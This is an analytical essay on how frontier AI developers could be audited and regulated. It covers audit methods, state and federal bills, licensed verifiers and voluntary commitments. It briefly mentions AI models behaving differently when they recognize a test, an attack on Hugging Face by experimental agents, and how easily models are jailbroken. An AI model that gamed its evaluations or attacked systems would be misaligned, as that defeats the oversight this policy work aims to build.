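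Auditing the whole company rather than one system is important because a model that passes its tests can still do harm. Thieves might steal it, or staff might use an unreleased version with fewer safeguards inside the company. *Frontier AI Auditing* would therefore have auditors examine software, computing hardware and governance together. They would go beyond a pure compliance audit by checking the company's claims and comparing its practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

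Each conclusion would come with conditions and would lapse automatically if those conditions were no longer met. For example, if an auditor approved a company's filter and the company then installed a different one, the auditor's conclusion would no longer apply.

AAL-2 is the highest level of audit that the leading developers could undergo soon, and it would not catch a company that lied carefully. Financial audits have a similar limit, since they offer "reasonable" rather than absolute assurance and sometimes miss a well-organized fraud. But investors have decades of experience judging what an audit opinion is worth, while an AI company's customers have almost none. Several contributors to *Frontier AI Auditing* also work for organizations that could carry out such audits, including Apollo Research, METR and UL Solutions. That is a reason to scrutinize their enthusiasm for auditing, but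 it also lends credibility to their admission that the two highest levels aren't yet possible.

### One audit, from claim to opinion

Suppose a company's framework prohibits releasing a model above its biological-risk threshold to customers until a separate team has tested the model's filter for weapons-related requests. In January, an auditor examines the previous year.

The company claims in its risk report that it followed this rule for every release. To check this, the auditor needs a criterion, an exact standard for deciding whether the claim is true. The rule doesn't define a release or a successful test, but an internal manual does. Under the manual, updates count as releases, and a filter passes if it blocks at least 990 of 1,000 test requests. The auditor uses these definitions and includes them in the audit report so that readers can judge whether they are lenient.

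The control is a lock in the release software, which should keep a model from customers until someone on the test team enters a signed, passing result. The auditor asks for this evidence:

- a list of the year's releases
- the signed results and the 1,000 test requests
- the log of everyone who used the release software
- interviews with two testers and two release engineers

The company could leave a problematic release off its list, so the auditor compares the list with records from the servers that run the models. Both show 140 releases. The auditor picks 30 at random, checks that each has a passing test result dated before its release, and repeats the test for five of them. The auditor finds no problem with 29 of the 30.

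The remaining release, an update for a large customer, is an exception. It went out on a Friday in May, and the test team didn't sign the result until the following Tuesday. The filter passed, blocking 993 requests. When the auditor asks how the lock opened without a signature, an engineer explains that eleven people can override it in an emergency. The log shows that they did so four times during the year. Three overrides restored service after an outage, using models that had already passed. The fourth allowed the May release because the customer was impatient, although there was no emergency.

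An auditor of financial controls judges a flaw's severity by what it could have let through, not only by what went wrong. By that standard this flaw is serious. Any of eleven engineers could have released a model with an untested filter, nobody reviewed the overrides, and the managers learned of the May release from the auditor. The filter worked, but only by luck. The auditor calls the override a material weakness, extending the accounting term from misstatements to unsafe releases.

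The auditor concludes that the company substantially complied with its rule, with one exception among the releases examined, but that its control over releases was not effective at the end of the year. The auditor recommends that two people approve each override and that a manager review it within a day. A press release could quote the finding on compliance and omit the finding on the control, which is a good reason to publish the report itself.

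This finding is useful, and comparing public documents would not have revealed it. But the auditor could not conclude that the company's releases were safe, or even that it had kept its promise every time. If seven of the 140 releases had broken the rule, a random sample of 30 would have had about an 18 percent chance of missing all seven.

The auditor also sampled only models that the company had placed above its threshold. If staff had wrongly rated a dangerous model as harmless, the rule would not have applied to it and the auditor would not have sampled it. The auditor could check that staff followed the rating procedure, but not that the resulting rating was correct. Tests of the model itself can also be unreliable, because a model that recognizes a test may behave differently afterwards.

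A filter that stops 993 known requests may not stop a skilled person who spends a week inventing new ones. The audit also does not establish that a pass mark of 990 is high enough. That would take an adequacy assessment, and legislators have differed over whether to ask for one.

### The audit clause in California's vetoed bill

California's Senate Bill 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. From 2026, it would have required their developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor would have assessed the company's compliance, listed any breaches, and examined its internal controls, including whether the senior people in charge had real authority. The company would have published a redacted report and given the attorney general the full version on request.

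The bill would also have required the chief technology officer or someone more senior to sign a yearly statement of compliance and explain how they had verified it. This is the closest any of these laws or bills has come to section 302.

The auditor's formal task was to judge compliance, but the same part of the bill banned the release of a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. To judge compliance with that ban, the auditor would have had to decide whether a company's models were safe enough. A bad report would not have stopped a release automatically, but the attorney general could have used it in court.

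Newsom objected mainly that SB 1047 singled out models by their cost and size instead of by how people used them. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) observed that state legislators then put more emphasis on transparency and less on liability, partly because of the fight over the bill.

### The Illinois act

The outside audit requirement returned in Illinois, where Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), Illinois was the third state to impose safety and transparency duties on large developers and the first to require an independent audit.

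The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses much the same definitions and framework rules as SB 53. From January 2028, it also requires developers with revenue above $500 million to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor must have access to technical experts in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the audit's result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor.

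The auditor must report whether the developer "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and recommend improvements. The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls in detail. The audit covers the act's whole section on frameworks, including the ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so the auditor has to consider whether the company told the truth as well as whether it followed its framework. But the auditor is not required to judge whether the framework is adequate, and would have no duty to report that it seemed dangerously weak.

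The auditor's access could be too limited. The act entitles the auditor to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of published documents, but it doesn't mention interviews or live systems. The developer may make the auditor read documents on its premises and may forbid notes. In the example above, the auditor would probably get the override log under this wording, but an engineer might be able to decline to explain the May release.

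The company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general. Both can request access to the report, but apparently still with the company's redactions. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy in their possession from public-records requests, so the legislature seems to have expected them to obtain one sometimes, but the act doesn't make clear how. If a developer redacted the pages on its release software for security reasons, the attorney general might never learn about the override.

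A bad report doesn't by itself require the developer to fix the problem, delay a release or hire the auditor again to check. But the developer commits a violation if it breaks its own framework or fails to have an audit. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A company with revenue at the $500 million threshold takes in $1 million in less than a day. The report may be most useful as evidence, since the attorney general could learn from it which promise the company broke, when and why. California had no such document when it started asking OpenAI questions.

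### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced a federal audit bill, H.R. 9925, on 23 July 2026. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists four cosponsors from both parties. The July text of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) provides for one outside check of compliance and another of adequacy.

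The compliance audit is yearly and applies to developers that have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Much of its wording matches the Illinois clause, but it gives the auditor access to staff and systems as well as documents. The company again publishes a redacted report, but it must also send an unredacted copy to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. If the report reveals a breach, the federal attorney general can seek a court order and up to $1 million per violation for each day it continues. State attorneys general who opt into the scheme can do the same.

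A second check applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary from the Canary Institute, estimates that there are roughly five. Each would have to hire an independent verification organization, a private body licensed by the Commerce Department, to assess continuously whether its framework is adequate. In the example above, the compliance auditor would examine the override, and the verifier would decide whether a pass mark of 990 was high enough. The verifier would also report on whether the company followed its framework, so the two checks overlap.

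The verifier must report at least every six months, and sends each report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, which gives the company no chance to soften it first. The rest follows a timetable:

1. Within 14 days, the company tells the verifier what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
2. Within another seven days, the verifier gives its opinion on whether that is enough.
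3. Within 30 days of receiving the original report, the company sends the Under Secretary the main findings and the verifier's opinion, and publishes a redacted version of the report.

If new information makes an earlier conclusion wrong, the verifier has seven days to file a supplement. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar measure, in which conclusions expire.

The standard itself is harder to apply. Safeguards are adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. Suppose a model would speed up drug research but has a one in 10,000 chance each year of helping someone kill a million people. The verifier would have to weigh an average of 100 deaths a year against the lives that new drugs might save. Neither number would come from a record like a signed test result, and two competent verifiers could easily disagree. A developer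 could also justify more risk by predicting greater benefits. The bill also has verifiers look for any "material weakness," but it doesn't explain how that accounting term applies to a decision about risks and benefits.

A bad assessment leads to recommendations, a public summary and a deadline for the company's reply. The July text doesn't directly require the company to carry out the recommendations, though it requires the Commerce Department to write rules on when corrective action becomes mandatory. The strongest response is only for emergencies. If a verifier finds that a model's safeguards are inadequate in a way that poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, provisional orders last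 45 days and final ones 90 days, and the Secretary isn't required to act. The commentary also points out that a verifier's referral is the only mandatory route to an emergency order, so developers below the top tier have no equivalent early warning. It adds that the bill provides no funding.

Most serious findings would fall between a minor flaw and an imminent catastrophe. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed the verification model and supports the bill, wants the government to have more ways to make companies fix such problems early. Without these measures, a developer could receive the same warning every six months, publish it each time with a reply, and carry on until Commerce's rules or an emergency stopped it.

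| | SB 1047, vetoed | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act, compliance audit | FRONTIER Act, assessment by verifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the outsider judges | Compliance, including with a ban on unreasonably risky releases | Compliance and internal controls | Compliance and internal controls | Adequacy, and also compliance |
| How often | Yearly | Yearly from 2028 | Yearly | At least every six months |
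| Officials who see the full report | Attorney general, on request | Unclear | Under Secretary | Under Secretary, and the attorney general on request |
| What a bad report triggers | A possible lawsuit | Possible penalties for the breaches it reveals | Possible daily penalties or a court order | Recommendations and a reply, then referral if catastrophe is imminent |

The Illinois act and the July federal bill each adopt only part of Sarbanes-Oxley. Both require the lead auditor to sign the report, but neither requires an executive to certify anything, so a chief executive could still say they didn't know about the override. Neither requires an internal audit team or a yearly assessment by management, so the controls may go untested between the outside auditor's visits. The Illinois act also provides no equivalent of the PCAOB to oversee companies' auditors, and the federal bill would license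 the verifiers but not the compliance auditors. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for a nonprofit body modeled on the PCAOB, with the power to withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

The July bill could also have blocked Illinois's audit requirement, because it would have barred states from imposing new obligations on developers in three areas, including third-party audits. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that Trahan released a summary of a revised bill on 19 November that would preserve state laws more protective than the federal one. The full text was still unpublished ten days later, so developers could not yet tell whether the audit provisions had changed too. If they have not, a large developer could need an audit that satisfies both laws. The federal compliance audit covers only the company's framework, while the Illinois audit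 also covers the company's public statements about risk.

In September, Obernolte said he hoped for a committee hearing in November and thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If the bill hasn't become law when the current Congress ends in early January, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

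## The case for licensed verifiers, an industry regulator or direct government approval

Suppose two developers each promise to filter out requests for help with biological weapons. One requires its filter to block 990 of 1,000 test requests, and the other requires 900. Auditors find that both companies tested every release as promised and that both filters just met their targets. Both companies pass, although the second filter lets through ten times as many dangerous requests. A more thorough audit would only give readers more confidence that the second company had kept its weak promise.

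In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) published *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal legislation. According to the plan, the state laws that make developers publish frameworks were necessary but don't guarantee that a framework is adequate. ARI and others want someone other than the audited company to set safety standards, as is done in accounting.

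Competition strengthens their case. *Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* argues that a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its computing power. If the second developer raised its target from 900 to 990, its filter would probably also refuse more harmless biology questions, and some customers would switch to a rival. A common standard would impose the same trade-off on every developer at once.

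Supporters of this approach still want audits, since a good standard achieves little if nobody checks compliance. They disagree about who should write the standard and who should be able to stop a release. Some would license private firms that compete for business, others would create a single industry-funded body, and others would give the job to the government.

### Private regulators that compete for business

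In April 2023 the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets" for AI. The government would set goals and license private regulators to work out how to meet them. Developers would have to hire one of these regulators but could choose which. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that supports the FRONTIER Act, expects a market like this to attract former engineers from AI companies, insurance veterans and experts from government safety institutes, and each firm to build a track record.

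A regulator's track record is less informative when the danger is a rare catastrophe. Suppose a lax regulator approves safeguards that leave a one in 1,000 chance of disaster each year. It has a 99 percent chance of getting through its first decade without one, so its record will probably look the same as a careful competitor's. The government would therefore have to judge regulators by their methods, which requires much of the expertise it hoped to get from them. Developers might also prefer whichever regulator was easiest to satisfy, as sellers of mortgage bonds did with rating agencies before 2008.

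Dean Ball designed a voluntary version in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would authorize as many private bodies as it wanted, and they would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking. Developers that opted in would have to meet a "heightened standard of care". The private body would examine the whole company, including its research practices and the models it uses internally, because models now change almost weekly and rules that define the frontier by model size soon go out of date.

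In return, the developer would be protected from tort claims, which are lawsuits by people who have suffered harm, when a customer caused the harm by misusing its model. Ball would keep other liability, including under civil rights and consumer protection law. He thinks a single government regulator would adapt too slowly. His scheme would be voluntary, so it would have to be more attractive than the status quo.

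### What California enacted

Ball was a fellow at the nonprofit Fathom when he wrote the paper. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026), a staff analysis, lists Fathom as the source of a state bill that was originally close to his plan. In one earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), the attorney general would have designated private bodies for renewable three-year terms. These bodies could have certified AI models and withdrawn certification from any that fell short. If a certified model later injured someone, a court would have presumed that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the injured person proved otherwise.

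Most of that disappeared before Governor Newsom signed the bill on 9 September 2026. Under the final text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, the scheme works like this:

1. The state's Government Operations Agency designates an auditor as an independent verification organization if the auditor has shown expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency must consider its staff, its methods and its independence from the companies it assesses.
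2. The company under assessment can pay the verifier at reasonable market rates, but the payment can't depend on the result.
3. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. The developer gets no immunity and no presumption in its favor.
4. The agency can suspend or end a designation. Its procedures must take account of failures to follow standards, false statements in an application or audit report, conflicts of interest, poor records, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on the verifier's integrity, objectivity or competence.

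Developers don't have to hire a verifier, and the third step gives them only a modest reason to do so. A Mondaq article suggests that courts might treat an audit as a mitigating factor, but notes that the clause's meaning is unclear. An injured person could also use an audit against a developer if the audit listed flaws that the developer hadn't fixed. A developer that expected an unflattering report might therefore prefer not to commission one.

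SB 813 does little to solve the adequacy problem. According to a California Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version would have had a state commission write a "minimum compliance standard" and an "advanced safety standard". The second would have included criteria for a system's safety and foreseeable risks. The final law requires neither standard. It defines covered audits as checks on the controls a company needs to comply with state law, which for a large frontier developer mainly means SB 53. SB 53 makes the developer follow its own framework, so a verifier could end up checking whether the filter blocked the promised 900 requests.

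Newsom signed Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan's registry bill, AB 1405, on the same day. It applies to everyone who sells these audits, including those who don't want the state's designation. From January 2029, auditors must register with the Government Operations Agency before offering such audits in California. They may not review their own earlier work or assign anyone who, within the past 12 months, was materially responsible at the client for the subject of the audit. They must keep their reports for ten years, and each report must describe the audit's limits and whether the company followed its internal safety standards. The agency can remove auditors that break the rules from the register and refer them to the attorney general.

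On 18 September Newsom also signed Executive Order N-9-26, which moved up some of the deadlines. The agency must now publish its criteria for verifiers by 1 May 2027, instead of the start of 2028, and open the registry during 2027. The order called for expert advice on placing verifiers inside frontier companies and having them check safety frameworks, transparency reports and risk assessments.

BSA, a software industry group, objected that the state should decide where it needs independent verification before it builds a system to regulate verifiers, and that the bill did too little to ensure verifiers were competent. BSA's members have an interest in avoiding audits, but California has in fact arranged to license verifiers before deciding how safe a frontier model must be. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, argues the opposite in a statement about the FRONTIER Act, reproduced by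 Capitol Releases. He says the technology changes faster than any law, so legislators should stop trying to write perfect rules and rely on competing verifiers who are "accountable for real-world outcomes".

### The price of a voluntary scheme

Ball's offer of protection from lawsuits is the most disputed part of his plan. Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to shut down a hospital's computers, and the hospital loses $50 million that it can't recover from the criminal. Under Ball's plan, it generally couldn't recover the money from the developer either. Now suppose an extra $5 million safeguard would have reduced the chance of this attack by 20 percentage points. A developer that expected to pay for the damage would have had good reason to buy the safeguard, which would have saved it $10 million in damages on average. With full protection, the developer would have had much less reason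 to buy a safeguard that its certifier didn't require.

Ball can reply that the deterrent he would give up is already weak. The hospital would have to show that the developer was careless and that the law should hold the developer responsible for someone else's crime. Courts have decided few cases like this. A lawsuit also comes after the attack, while a certifier could demand a better filter beforehand. Whether certification is worth giving up that deterrent depends on how strict the certifiers are, and a developer that can choose among several has some influence over that.

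ARI rejects the trade altogether. Under its blueprint, passing an examination would not give a developer immunity or even a presumption in its favor, and private verifiers would lose any protection of their own once the public depended on their work. ARI can be this strict because its scheme is compulsory. A legislature willing to require certification doesn't have to trade away the hospital's right to sue to get developers to take part. A voluntary scheme has to offer developers something, and California now offers them very little.

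### A regulator that the industry pays for

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private body, funded by American brokerage firms, that regulates those firms under the SEC's supervision. It writes rules for them, examines them, and can fine or expel them. A firm generally can't sell securities to the public without being a member, so expulsion usually puts it out of business.

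Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a similar body for AI in July 2026. In *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, he suggests that independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers sit on its board, and that the industry provide most of its funding. The body would choose benchmarks, and any model that scored high enough on them would count as a frontier model. Developers would at first submit these models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test them for dangerous abilities in areas such as cybersecurity and biology, and for signs of deception or attempts to get around safeguards.

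Once the tests had proved reliable, a frontier model would have to pass them before its developer could deploy it in the United States. The requirement could cover foreign models and models whose weights anyone can download. The body would eventually write its own tests and keep them secret from developers, who could otherwise train their models to pass them. Hassabis would also let the body coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough.

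Under this plan, an outside body would set the pass mark, so a developer couldn't improve its result by promising less. But much of what a safety framework covers would remain voluntary. Hassabis would only encourage developers to maintain strong security, vet key staff and pay for enough safety research. A test shortly before release would also come too late to prevent accidents during development, such as the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental agents.

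*Adapting Financial Regulation's Institutional Model for Frontier AI* contains a fuller design for an industry regulator. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by a supervising agency. If there were five member companies, it would take at least six independent directors to outvote them. Developers would lend research and safety staff to the committees that write the audit rules. Industry money would let the regulator pay market salaries, which a government agency usually can't. The regulator could also require expert teams to attack each model before release.

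An industry body might also help companies cooperate on safety. Ball points out that competitors who share safety information directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need an intermediary, which could be the government or a private regulator.

The obvious danger is that the companies would control their own regulator, and critics can point to FINRA's history. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favoring the firms that fund it over small investors. Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional fine than to comply. FINRA also gained the power to put a warning label on high-risk brokerages, but it labelled none in the first year. The consultancy SLCG thought at least 13 deserved the label. SLCG isn't neutral, since it advises law firms that bring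 securities cases, but zero is still strikingly low.

Supporters of the fuller design reply that companies can capture any regulator, and that AI companies already influence policy through private lobbying, whereas a formal body would at least give the government and outsiders a defined role. That is true, but the companies could join the body and keep lobbying. An AI body would also be more vulnerable to a member leaving than FINRA, which has more than 3,000 member firms and could survive losing any one of them. A body with five members would lose a large part of its budget if one left. Compulsory membership would solve this problem, which is one reason the length of the voluntary stage matters. Yoshua Bengio, a deep learning pioneer who now runs an AI safety nonprofit, told Kahn's readers that he understood the pragmatic case for starting voluntarily but wanted a precise plan for making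 the rules mandatory, plus independent audits of whether companies had met them.

Hassabis hoped the body would be running before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Kahn, citing Bloomberg, writes that the Trump administration was considering a version supervised by the SEC. In September the chief executives of Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump, which AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) describes as voluntary and focused largely on measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. A White House group has since given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external auditors. This is a step toward verification, but an auditor without a common standard would still have to pass both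 filters in the example at the start of this section.

### Federal standards and the power to block a model

ARI proposes that a federal regulator write the standard. Its plan covers developers that have started training a model with at least 10^26 computing operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each company would still write its own framework, but it would have to meet federal minimums for five kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction and explosives, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation, and loss of control. The regulator would update these minimums on a fixed cycle and could let companies meet them in new ways as the science improved, but it could never lower the margin of safety.

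In the example of the two filters, the regulator might set the minimum at 990. The second developer would then have to improve its filter, and neither developer could later lower its standard to 900. If one of them showed that blocking 998 was feasible, the regulator could require everyone to do so in the next cycle.

ARI would eventually let private verifiers help check compliance, but the government would always judge adequacy itself, because how much danger the public should accept is a policy question. Ball would let several private bodies try different answers to that question. His approach makes more sense if adequacy is mainly a technical problem that competitors can solve by experimenting, and ARI's if it is mainly a decision about who has to bear a risk.

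Federal teams would do all the checking at first. Some would test models, and others would examine safety practices continuously, as the Federal Reserve does at the largest banks. If enough good verifiers emerged for a type of risk, each developer would choose one to work alongside the government's examiners. Later, the developer would choose one verifier and the government would assign another, so that a lenient report would stand out against a stricter one. Developers would pay fees into a fund run by the regulator, and no verifier could earn more than a set share of its revenue from a single developer.

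Senior officials could also halt the development, internal use or release of a dangerous model in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or imminent. ARI expects officials to use this power rarely, because each framework would have to set its own conditions for stopping.

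Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in June 2026 for a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must certify a new type of aircraft before it can carry passengers. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts his plan with Hassabis's because Amodei wanted a federal agency that could block models from its first day. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* summarizes the details he added on 30 November. Companies would have to assess a model's risks before training it or using it internally. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with "employee-like access", and companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor. Amodei still opposes a complete pause. Representative Greg Casar replied that slowing down isn't enough, and he and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed banning AI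 that is too powerful for people to control.

Several members of Congress have written similar ideas into bills. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares two new proposals with the revised FRONTIER Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest toward licensing, because developers would need approval before releasing any advanced model. Schiff had also argued for independent monitors inside AI companies in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026).

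The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy. It would put government evaluators inside the companies, hold developers liable when their models harm outsiders in ways nobody intended, and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow. Most of its provisions would take effect only after 18 months.

| | Who sets the safety standard | Who checks | Who can block a release |
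|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary certification with tort protection | Competing private bodies | The same bodies | Nobody, but an uncertified developer can be sued over misuse |
| California's SB 813 | Nobody sets a general one | A designated verifier, if the company hires one | Nobody |
| Industry body like FINRA | The body | The body, with federal help | The body, once its tests become mandatory |
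| ARI blueprint | A federal regulator | Federal examiners, perhaps later with private verifiers | Federal officials in an emergency, then a court |
| MONITOR Act | A federal regulator | The regulator's evaluation program | The regulator, which must approve each advanced model |

Other proposals would license the company itself. Representative Pramila Jayapal has outlined federal charters for AI companies, modeled on national bank licensing. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that executives would sign quarterly certifications of safety and compliance under penalty of perjury, much as section 302 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes them certify a company's accounts. High-risk systems would also need federal approval before release. Jayapal has not yet introduced the outline as a bill.

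California could act before Congress does. According to Wiblin, the recommendations Newsom published in November include letting the state order a model's shutdown in an emergency and limit how much computing power a company gives to AI systems doing AI research. The incoming governor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to follow through. Democrats take control of Congress in January, but Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back. Supporters of these bills don't yet have the votes to override a veto.

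### Whether the government could do the job

To decide whether to block a model, a government needs people who understand the model. The Commerce Department's testing center, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has had trouble keeping a director. Kahn reports that the administration replaced its first choice because he had once worked for Anthropic, and that his successor resigned after about three months. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that a requirement for government approval would only be as strong as CAISI's ability to keep up with every frontier release.

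An understaffed agency could delay useful models for months or approve dangerous ones without proper scrutiny. Under a bill from Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, the National Security Agency would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. That protects companies from endless delay, but a dangerous model could reach the public because the reviewers were too busy.

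Experience in other industries doesn't entirely settle these doubts. The FAA had certified aircraft for decades when it reviewed the 737 MAX, and it still left much of the review to Boeing's own employees. A new AI regulator would be even more tempted to rely on the developers' staff, who know the models best.

But a shortage of experts would hurt private verifiers too. Gottheimer argues that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government might be able to assess them faster and more independently than a private industry built from nothing. ARI wants dedicated funding and special hiring powers for the examiners. It expects a lack of time to limit them sooner than a lack of skill, and would bring in private verifiers mainly to help with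 the volume of work.

Political interference may be a harder problem to solve than a lack of expertise. An official who can block a release can also use that power to punish a company that criticizes the president or help one that supports him. What happened to CAISI's first director suggests that this risk is real. Ball cites political pressures as one of his reasons for preferring private bodies.

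Keeping the power out of law wouldn't necessarily prevent its abuse, though. Trump's executive order of 2 June created a voluntary system for testing models and expressly did not authorize mandatory licensing. Yet ARI writes that the administration regularly prevents frontier releases on criteria it hasn't specified, and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalize what the administration already does. If they are right, a developer whose model the White House dislikes has no published standard to meet. Under ARI's plan, the developer would know the criteria in advance, and the government would have to take its evidence to a judge within 72 hours or let its order lapse.

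## The case for voluntary commitments, and whether enforcement weakens promises

Most of these proposals would let someone outside a company punish it for breaking its safety promises. Defenders of voluntary frameworks expect companies to respond by promising less. Some defenders want much stricter regulation of the whole industry, but they think a company's own framework works best as a public plan that the company can correct when it finds mistakes.

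### Why a company might want room to change its mind

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between September 2023 and July 2026, and the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) shows how quickly testing methods go out of date. The company originally planned full tests at least every three months. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because teams were running frequent tests instead of better ones. It also removed a fixed rule about how much computing power to use when drawing out a model's abilities. If legislators had copied the 2023 policy into a statute, Anthropic might still have to use methods that it abandoned for good reasons.

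Early rules can also misdirect effort. Holden Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea of these policies in 2023 and later led the rewrite of Anthropic's. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, recalls that a promise to protect model weights led Anthropic to focus on a few security measures, especially limits on how fast data can leave its servers. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many smaller improvements that would have protected it against more kinds of attack.

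National Law Review points out that detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete, while a requirement for effective controls and independent testing may last much longer. The risk of obsolescence is therefore a good argument against writing particular tests and safeguards into law, but a weaker one against requiring companies to have a plan and follow it.

Restraint by a single company may also achieve little. The two developers' filters block 990 and 900 of every 1,000 requests for help with biological weapons. Suppose the stricter company withdraws its model for six months to improve its filter, and half of its 1,000 dangerous requests go to the other company. The stricter filter would have let through 10 of the 1,000, but the weaker one lets through 50 of the 500, so the pause makes things worse. The pause would reduce the danger if only the stricter company's model could give useful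 help.

But this is a reason to bind every developer. Anthropic partly agrees, writing in its policy that the best way to carry out its recommendations for the industry is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, reply that the company's lobbying for stronger rules falls short of what its own reasoning calls for.

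Liability could also lead companies to make vaguer promises. Suppose a developer is considering a promise of four weeks of outside testing, and sees a 20 percent chance that it will have to stop after three. If the fine is $1 million, as it could be for a first violation in Illinois, the promise has an expected cost of $200,000, while a promise to test "where appropriate" costs nothing. For a company with $500 million in revenue, this fine probably wouldn't discourage the promise much, but it wouldn't do much to deter a breach either. If a breach also led to a $150 million shareholder settlement, the expected cost would rise by $30 million, and the company's lawyers would have a strong reason to prefer the vaguer wording.

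Losing the clearer promise would matter, because promises can change conduct even when nobody can enforce them. Anthropic promised to make its models resist jailbreaks (attempts to get around safeguards) when users ask about chemical and biological weapons. Keeping that promise required researchers to build new filters, engineers to run them cheaply, and sales staff to deal with customers whose harmless questions were blocked. Karnofsky believes the company would not have achieved the same resistance without something very much like the policy, but he worked on the project he was judging. A critic who replied beneath his post estimates that anyone can still jailbreak essentially any model with about ten hours of effort, though the critic admits to having thought about this for perhaps five hours. Still, the promise seems to have made several departments do work they would otherwise have put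 off, even though it had no legal force.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, Trump's preferred term for AI. The company signatories were Sundar Pichai (Google), Dario Amodei (Anthropic), Mark Zuckerberg (Meta), Greg Brockman (OpenAI), Elon Musk (xAI) and Jensen Huang (Nvidia). Zuckerberg reportedly pitched the idea at a state dinner and then wrote the text (Stan, 2026, *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*). Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the signing meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

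The accord is about a page long. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of it, including the four layers of checks that each company agreed to set up:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, during both training and deployment. The controls cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and should stop models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
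2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are operating as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure the company acts on them.

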